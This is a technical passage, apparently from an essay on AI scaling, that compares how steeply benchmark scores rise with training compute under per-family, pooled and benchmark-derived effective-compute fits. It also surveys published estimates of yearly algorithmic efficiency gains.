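| GSM8K | 11.4 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| IFEval | 7.9 | 8.1 | 4.7 |

GPQA is weak evidence for a common curve, because most of these open models score close to chance on it and any fit that predicts a low score will look accurate. HellaSwag is stronger evidence, because its scores vary widely and using a single intercept for all families increases the prediction error by only 0.4 points. Family matters most on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on the test task has large effects on MMLU and GSM8K scores, and instruction tuning directly improves the skill that IFEval measures. A pooled width is therefore probably less distorted for HellaSwag than for MMLU, although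 small prediction errors alone don't prove it.

### Letting each family have its own slope

One model from the test family isn't enough to estimate that family's slope. In a second experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues included the family's two smallest models in the fits, just enough to give a simple compute curve its own intercept and slope in each family. The table compares average errors on the first leaderboard, in percentage points.

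| Family | One model seen, compute curve with shared slope | Two models seen, compute curve with own slope | Two models seen, *Sloth* with two skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 9.1 | 20.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Pythia | 5.1 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

The compute curve's predictions got worse in all five families when it was fitted to two models instead of one. The same happened for BLOOM, OPT and RWKV (a family with a different architecture). The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the models left to predict after fitting two are larger on average and so further from the fitted ones. But *Sloth* predicted the same models, and its shared slopes kept the errors much lower.

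This is expected because a slope fitted to only two models has a large sampling error. It doesn't show that the families have equal slopes. A wrong but stable slope can predict better than a correct one estimated from two noisy scores, especially when both scores are near chance.

### Precision in exchange for an assumption

None of these comparisons measures a width. A wrong intercept can cause large prediction errors without changing the width. For example, on the LLaMA curve for MMLU, with β ≈ 1.65, an offset error of 0.3 OOMs moves predictions near the midpoint by about 9 percentage points, but the rise still takes 2.7 OOMs. The large gain from family intercepts is good evidence that families differ in efficiency. Whether those differences make a pooled curve too wide or too narrow can't be determined from prediction errors, because it depends on how the differences vary with compute.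 No published study seems to report both pooled and per-family widths for the same models and benchmark.

The gain in precision from a shared slope is easier to calculate. In the earlier example, two models one OOM apart gave a slope of 1.69 with a standard error of 0.47, and a width of 2.6 ± 0.7 OOMs. If ten such families have the same slope, the standard error of the shared estimate is 0.47/√10 ≈ 0.15 and the width is 2.6 ± 0.2 OOMs. A pooled fit would be similarly precise, but unlike the shared-slope fit, it would not be protected against a trend in efficiency between families.

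An analyst can test the assumption by fitting separate slopes and checking whether they vary more than expected from their standard errors. With ten two-model families, this test is weak. It has an 80% chance of detecting unequal slopes at the 5% level only if the true slopes have a standard deviation of at least about 0.7 per OOM. Slopes within one standard deviation of 1.69 would then correspond to widths from 1.8 to 4.4 OOMs. Even with 30 families, the test would only just detect a spread in widths from about 2.1 to 3.5 OOMs. The slopes could therefore differ enough to matter to a developer even if the test finds no difference, and the slopes of the LLaMA generations do seem to differ.

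How the fit treats the intercepts also matters. *Sloth* estimates each family's intercept freely. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, keep the shared slopes but treat the intercepts as random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. They prove that, if the model is right, the estimated slopes approach the true ones as the number of families grows, even if each family has only a few members. This is an advantage over per-family fits, which do not improve as more families are added.

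However, random intercepts have the weakness shown in Hamaker and Grasman's simulation. If developers with bigger budgets have better recipes, the shared slope can include some of that trend. An analyst who wants to measure a width rather than make a forecast is safer with free intercepts.

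## Compute equivalents estimated from benchmark scores

*Sloth* predicts benchmark scores from parameters and tokens. Ruan and colleagues instead start from a model's benchmark scores and calculate how much compute a reference family would need to match them. The result is a kind of effective compute that can be calculated even for models whose developers do not disclose the data, architecture or token count.

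### Turning scores into Llama 2 compute

The main dataset has 77 base models from 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues first reduce these scores to three principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores. PC-1 is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks and captures nearly 80% of the variation. Pimpale and colleagues used this kind of capability measure in their backtest. PC-2 gives extra weight to mathematics and code, and PC-3 mostly to programming. Together, the three components capture about 97% of the variation.

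Within a family, PC-1 rises roughly linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. This is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it would be with more models, because many families have only three or four, and three points that rise in order usually lie fairly close to a line. The other two components follow log compute less closely.

To predict a new task, they fit a sigmoid in the three components. The logit of the score is

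P = α + β₁ × PC-1 + β₂ × PC-2 + β₃ × PC-3

If the components are linear in log compute within a family, P is too. For a reference family with P = wx + b, any other model's equivalent position on the compute axis is

x = (P − b) / w

Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as the reference, so x is the log of the compute at which a Llama 2 model would have the same P. Llama 2 comes in three sizes, trained with 8.4 × 10²² to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the scale depends on the line through those three models.

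For two-digit multiplication, the published line is P = 2.22x − 4.45, where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. LLaMA 7B's benchmark scores give P = −0.85, so x = 3.60/2.22 = 1.62 and the equivalent compute is 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, compared with an actual compute of 4.0 × 10²² FLOP. The table gives results of the same calculation for other models and for a second task, using the published coefficients and scores.

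| Model | Raw compute (FLOP) | Llama 2 equivalent, two-digit multiplication | Llama 2 equivalent, three-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²² |
| LLaMA 7B | 4.0 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²² |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 9.4 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²² | 5.0 × 10²² |
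| LLaMA 65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.2 × 10²³ | 8.0 × 10²³ |

BLOOM moves about 0.9 OOMs to the left and ends up close to LLaMA 7B. Phi-2 moves to the right by 1.1 OOMs on one task and 0.6 on the other, so its estimated efficiency differs even between two arithmetic tasks. On both the 6ND axis and the predicted-loss axis, Phi-2 was next to Pythia 12B or to its left. The benchmark-based axis separates the two models because it uses their scores.

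### Predicting four tasks with abrupt rises

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: word unscrambling, questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They fitted the sigmoids to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the performance of the other 30. This split made prediction too easy for the arithmetic tasks, since many of the weaker models were already near perfect, so they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value, about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to compute the axis, because its problems contain arithmetic.

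On all four tasks, raw compute gave a much higher mean squared error on the held-out models than the three components did, and it also fitted the weaker models worse. The components' advantage didn't depend much on where the data was split. Across different splits on the emergent tasks, they had a clearly lower overall error in 7 of 8 set-ups. Raw compute did reasonably well on BBH, possibly because an average over many tasks is less noisy than a single task.

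They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The predictions for the four tasks matched the new results well. The predictions for GSM8K without written-out reasoning were somewhat off, but still better than predictions from compute.

This is a good test of whether the sigmoids overfit the original models, but it doesn't test forecasting from compute, because the inputs were the new models' own benchmark scores. Someone who knew only the training budget of Llama 3.1 405B would also have had to predict its scores on the eight benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues later clarified that their predictions start from benchmark results, not training FLOP.

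Their published slopes translate directly into widths. The width is 4.39 divided by the slope, in OOMs of Llama 2 compute.

| Task | Slope | Width (OOMs) | Midpoint (Llama 2 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 0.8 | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Persian questions | 2.32 | 1.9 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Word unscrambling | 2.00 | 2.2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
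| GSM8K, written-out reasoning | 2.04 | 2.2 | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 1.09 | 4.0 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| BBH, written-out reasoning | 1.62 | 2.7 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| BBH, direct answers | 1.26 | 3.5 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |

Three-digit subtraction goes from 10% to 90% with only about six times more compute, even after the correction for differences between families. So at least one of the abrupt rises in the 2022 plots doesn't seem to come from combining model families with different training recipes. The other three emergent tasks need 80 to 160 times more compute for the same rise, which looks smooth if enough models fall within that range.

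Several of these widths depend on long extrapolations. The midpoint for Persian questions is at five times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, and the midpoint for GSM8K with direct answers is at nearly 30 times. The fits can still produce a definite width because Ruan and colleagues restrict the sigmoid's height to between 0.8 and 1, and the fitted height is 1 for nearly every task. This assumption of a full-height curve affects the widths, as the penalty did when Zhang, Jin and colleagues left the floor and ceiling free, but its effect is less obvious.

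Letting models write out their reasoning on GSM8K reduces the width from 4.0 OOMs to 2.2 and lowers the midpoint by 1.7 OOMs. The models and questions are the same in both cases, so a table of widths should state how the models answered.

### The reference family sets the width

The axis is in Llama 2 FLOP, so the width of 2.0 OOMs for two-digit multiplication applies to scaling up Llama 2's recipe. P may change with compute at a different rate in another family. The next table shows each family's slope, which is the change in P between its smallest and largest models divided by the change in log compute, and the width that slope implies for the same task.

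| Reference family | Slope of P per OOM | Width for two-digit multiplication (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Pythia | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| BLOOM | 1.0 | 4.4 |

Every row uses the same task and the same fitted relation between benchmarks and task, yet the width more than doubles from top to bottom. Some of this difference is an artifact of P, which is a weighted sum of raw accuracies. The smaller Pythia and BLOOM models are at chance on MMLU and near zero on HumanEval, a programming test, so P can't rise much with size however fast the models improve. The gap between LLaMA and Llama 2 is harder to explain this way, although each of those slopes comes from only two models.

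Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency may vary within a family and that they don't account for this. They also express their curves for written-out reasoning in terms of the compute of several families. Phi models start to benefit from it at lower compute than other families but then improve less steeply, and DeepSeek-Coder shows a similar pattern. A single sideways shift can't reproduce that difference, so effective compute has to be stated relative to a named family, and the conversion between families changes with the amount of compute.

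### Noise that the score and the axis share

A more basic objection is that the horizontal axis is itself estimated from benchmark scores. If a model scores high on several tests by luck, its point moves both up and to the right, which can make the points follow a curve more closely than they should.

A simple case shows what this does to the width. Suppose that the axis is the average of K benchmarks' logits, divided by their common slope β, and that the plotted score is one of the K. Each logit has independent noise with variance σ², and the true log effective compute has variance V across models. Then

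covariance of logit and axis = βV + σ²/(Kβ)

variance of axis = V + σ²/(Kβ²)

and their ratio, the fitted slope, is exactly β. Noise in the axis would normally flatten the line, but the shared part cancels the flattening. The width is therefore right, while the scatter around the line is too small, with a variance of σ²(1 − 1/K) instead of σ². With a single benchmark the fit would be perfect whatever the benchmark measured.

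If the plotted benchmark is noisier than the others, the cancellation fails and the curve comes out too narrow. For example, if V is 1, K is 8 and the typical noise is equivalent to 0.5 OOMs, a plotted benchmark with twice that noise would give a curve about 7% too narrow. Leaving the plotted benchmark out of the axis removes the circularity but makes the curve about 4% too wide. Ruan and colleagues keep their target tasks separate from the benchmarks behind the axis, so their method is closer to this second case.

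These errors are small because averaging over eight benchmarks removes most independent noise. But the fitted weights aren't equal, and in the formula for three-digit subtraction, HumanEval and XWinograd (pronoun questions in several languages) have by far the largest. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 30% has a standard error of 3.6 points, and an error of that size alone moves a model by 0.13 OOMs on the axis. There is also no obvious reason why a pronoun test should predict subtraction so strongly, so XWinograd's weight may partly reflect which families happened to be good at both.

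Averaging doesn't remove influences that raise many scores together, such as training on the test task. If a model family has trained on questions with lettered answers, its scores rise on every benchmark in that format, which makes its estimated efficiency too high. On a plot of another lettered-answer test, its models move along the curve, and the width doesn't change. On a test in a different format, they land too far to the right, which flattens the curve. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the fit in published work comes from shared noise of either kind.

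### A common scale for models and benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new models appear. It gives every model one capability score θ and every benchmark a difficulty d and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it works even though most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, their results on B link all three benchmarks. To fix the scale, the fit sets WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

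Neither compute nor release date enters this fit, which makes it possible to compare capability with compute afterwards. Within a family, the paper uses

θ = k ln C + b

where C is training compute, k is the gain in capability per unit of log compute and b measures the quality of the recipe. Combining the two formulas gives the width of any benchmark within a family as 1.91/(αk) OOMs, since k refers to natural logarithms.

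Only three families had enough suitable data to estimate the constant k, which is about 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168 before rounding. A benchmark's width would therefore be 1.5 times as large for Llama 3.1 as for LLaMA. The paper does not explain the low value for Llama 3.1 and treats it with some suspicion, but found no good reason to exclude it.

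The width of an individual benchmark on this scale can include scores below chance. For WinoGrande, with α = 1, the average k gives a width of 11 OOMs, but the published sigmoid starts at zero and guessing earns 50%, so half of that width would lie below chance. The current index avoids this problem because, as Epoch AI explains, it rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero. It also adjusts the maximum for benchmarks with known errors. The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

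The data also don't determine the shape of the curve. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits about as well as the sigmoid, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. If both have the same slope at the midpoint, the straight line's 10%-to-90% width is 0.73 times the sigmoid's.

A single capability score doesn't show which tasks a model is better or worse at. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which tests identifying places from images. Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set the record on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored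 167. An axis based on the overall index places Astra to the right of Fable 5.1 on both mathematics and coding plots, so one of the two must look out of place on the coding plot.

Such displacements widen a sigmoid fitted to scores, just as other scatter does. An error of 0.1 capability units equals 0.26 OOMs at the average k. The paper also found that capability scores from benchmarks that developers advertise were 0.12 units higher (about 0.3 OOMs) than scores from benchmarks they don't, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large.

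### Frontier models on raw compute

The same data can be used to estimate how much a pooled curve through the best models misstates a family's width. Among models that were the most capable at their release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, partly because of better recipes. With k set to its average of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year. Estimates of this factor for individual families range from 1 to 50, including statistical uncertainty.

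The following calculation uses these figures but isn't in the paper. If 0.30 of the 0.55 units came from better recipes, extra compute supplied the other 0.25. A family that scaled up with a fixed recipe would gain 0.25 units over the same increase in compute. The sigmoid through frontier models is therefore 0.55/0.25 times as steep as the family's own and 0.46 times as wide. The benchmark's slope α appears in both widths and cancels, so the ratio is the same for every benchmark.

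| Slope taken from | k | Capability gain from better recipes (units a year) | Implied growth in compute | Frontier width relative to family width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 4.0× a year | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4.3× a year | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 3.5× a year | 0.27 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 4.5× a year | 0.46 |

On the LLaMA curve for MMLU, for instance, going from 10% to 90% takes 2.7 OOMs, or 460 times more compute. A curve through frontier models would show the same rise over about 1.2 OOMs, or 16 times more compute. Effective compute gives the wider curve here because it adds the efficiency gains to the horizontal distance between models.

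The implied growth in compute, calculated by subtracting one capability rate from another, is close to the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. This agreement makes the calculation more credible, although the two capability rates don't cover exactly the same models. The 0.55 rate includes every model that led at its release, while the 0.30 rate leaves out distilled models and those without a compute estimate.

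The statistical uncertainty is large. Across the 95% intervals, the gain from better recipes ranges from 0.05 units a year using Llama 2's slope to 0.49 using Llama 3.1's. With total growth held at 0.55, the frontier width could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 times the family width. Every ratio in that range is below 1, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

Recent frontier models don't always use more compute than earlier ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with roughly a fifth of the training compute, but GPT-5 has the higher capability score. A sigmoid fitted to those two models slopes downward. Much of the recent progress also came from reasoning models, and the compute figures don't fully capture their extra training and longer answers. The ratio of 0.46 is an average over several years and could be badly wrong for any short period.

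A pooled fit usually includes non-frontier models. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits one line to all models with compute estimates and gets k = 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24), compared with 0.168 for the average family. The paper calls the difference a bias, caused by algorithms improving while compute budgets grew. The pooled curve is 0.168/0.22 = 0.76 times as wide as the average family's. It is also narrower than each of the three families' curves, though only slightly narrower than Llama 2's.

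This may be the closest the literature comes to directly comparing pooled and per-family widths. The distortion is about half as large as among frontier models alone, probably because the full dataset includes many small recent models, which are efficient despite their low compute. The comparison uses straight lines on capability, so it leaves out the flattening that scatter causes in a sigmoid fitted to scores. With enough scatter, the pooled sigmoid could still be as wide as a single family's.

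Adjusting for release year reverses the result. In the same appendix's regression with a yearly trend, capability at fixed compute rises by 0.37 units a year, equivalent to a 20-fold yearly gain in efficiency. These figures imply that k is 0.37/ln 20 ≈ 0.12, which makes the width roughly 1.4 times the family average. Whitfill's argument about selection would explain this if, among models of the same age, those with less compute tend to have better recipes. Errors in the compute figures would shift the slope in the same direction. An analyst could report a width 24% too small or 36% too large from one dataset, depending only on whether the regression included the year.

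### How fast does efficiency grow?

The narrowing at the frontier depends on the factor 1 + κ, where κ is the ratio of efficiency growth to compute growth. Published rates of efficiency growth vary widely. The last column below is based on the assumptions that compute grows 4.1-fold a year and that frontier models gain efficiency at the stated rate.

| Estimate | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Frontier width relative to family width |
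|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Controlled training runs | 1.57× | 0.76 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 0.66 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Published losses | 3× | 0.56 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability scores | 6× | 0.44 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from several studies | 10× | 0.38 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60× | 0.26 |

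The 10-fold figure is Anson Ho's personal best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). It includes post-training and has an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, which corresponds to relative widths from 0.67 down to 0.27.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability. This measures how quickly models using less compute catch up with older leaders, but it is a poor measure of the leaders' own efficiency. Models that catch up have high scores at low compute, so including them in a pooled fit widens the curve. The 0.26 in the table is therefore probably far too low.

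*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar criticism of three well-known estimates that happen to agree. All three imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, but two are for training and the third is for the cost of running a model.

The lowest figure comes from the study with the cleanest design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer model recipes by a factor of 3.7.

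Those factors would multiply to 44, or 1.65 OOMs. The measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold (1.2 OOMs) over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined individual improvements to a small model. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding up the published gains for each part of a recipe would therefore overstate a family's efficiency offset.

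Patel and Han expected a lower rate than earlier studies found because their models are small and their experiments leave out synthetic data, tokenizers and everything after pretraining. The choice of benchmark also affects the estimates. Models trained on the Pile did much worse than models trained on an older, smaller web dataset, probably because the Pile's patents, court opinions and scientific papers don't help much with simple multiple-choice questions.

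### Gains that depend on scale

These conversions all assume that a better recipe saves the same percentage of compute at every scale. If the saving grows with compute, the new recipe's curve is steeper, and anyone who scales up with that recipe would see some of the frontier curve's narrowness.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most measured progress between 2012 and 2023 came from improvements whose benefit grows with compute. Their results, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, give a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule to Hoffmann and colleagues' contributes 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a log scale. At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements they tested give a combined gain of less than 10-fold.

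With gains like these, the choice of reference recipe changes the measured rate of progress as well as the width. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the same models' advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

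When one architecture's compute advantage over another grows with scale, converting its compute to the other's equivalent makes a transition wider. Epoch AI estimates the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If those are the transformer's compute figures, a transition across that range spans 1.5 orders of magnitude of transformer compute and 2.1 of LSTM-equivalent compute. A developer building transformers needs the 1.5 figure, since the 2.1 figure describes how much more compute an LSTM developer would need, which is of little practical use today.

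The evidence for such large effects comes from very small models. The LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline totals extrapolate by around five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also found that changing the estimated scaling exponents affects the totals, and they didn't experiment with data, which may behave differently. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. In that case, better data would shift a recipe's curve to the left and flatten it.

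For the models on today's plots, the LLaMA generations offer a limited check on whether better recipes mainly made the curve steeper. If they had, k should have risen from one generation to the next, but it went from 0.18 to 0.20 and then fell to 0.12. These are only three families from one developer, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats the last value as doubtful. Still, the trend gives no sign that scaling up a recent recipe would produce a curve nearly as steep as the one through frontier models. The two transitions that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total also happened before Meta released the first LLaMA models, so they can't explain efficiency gains since then.
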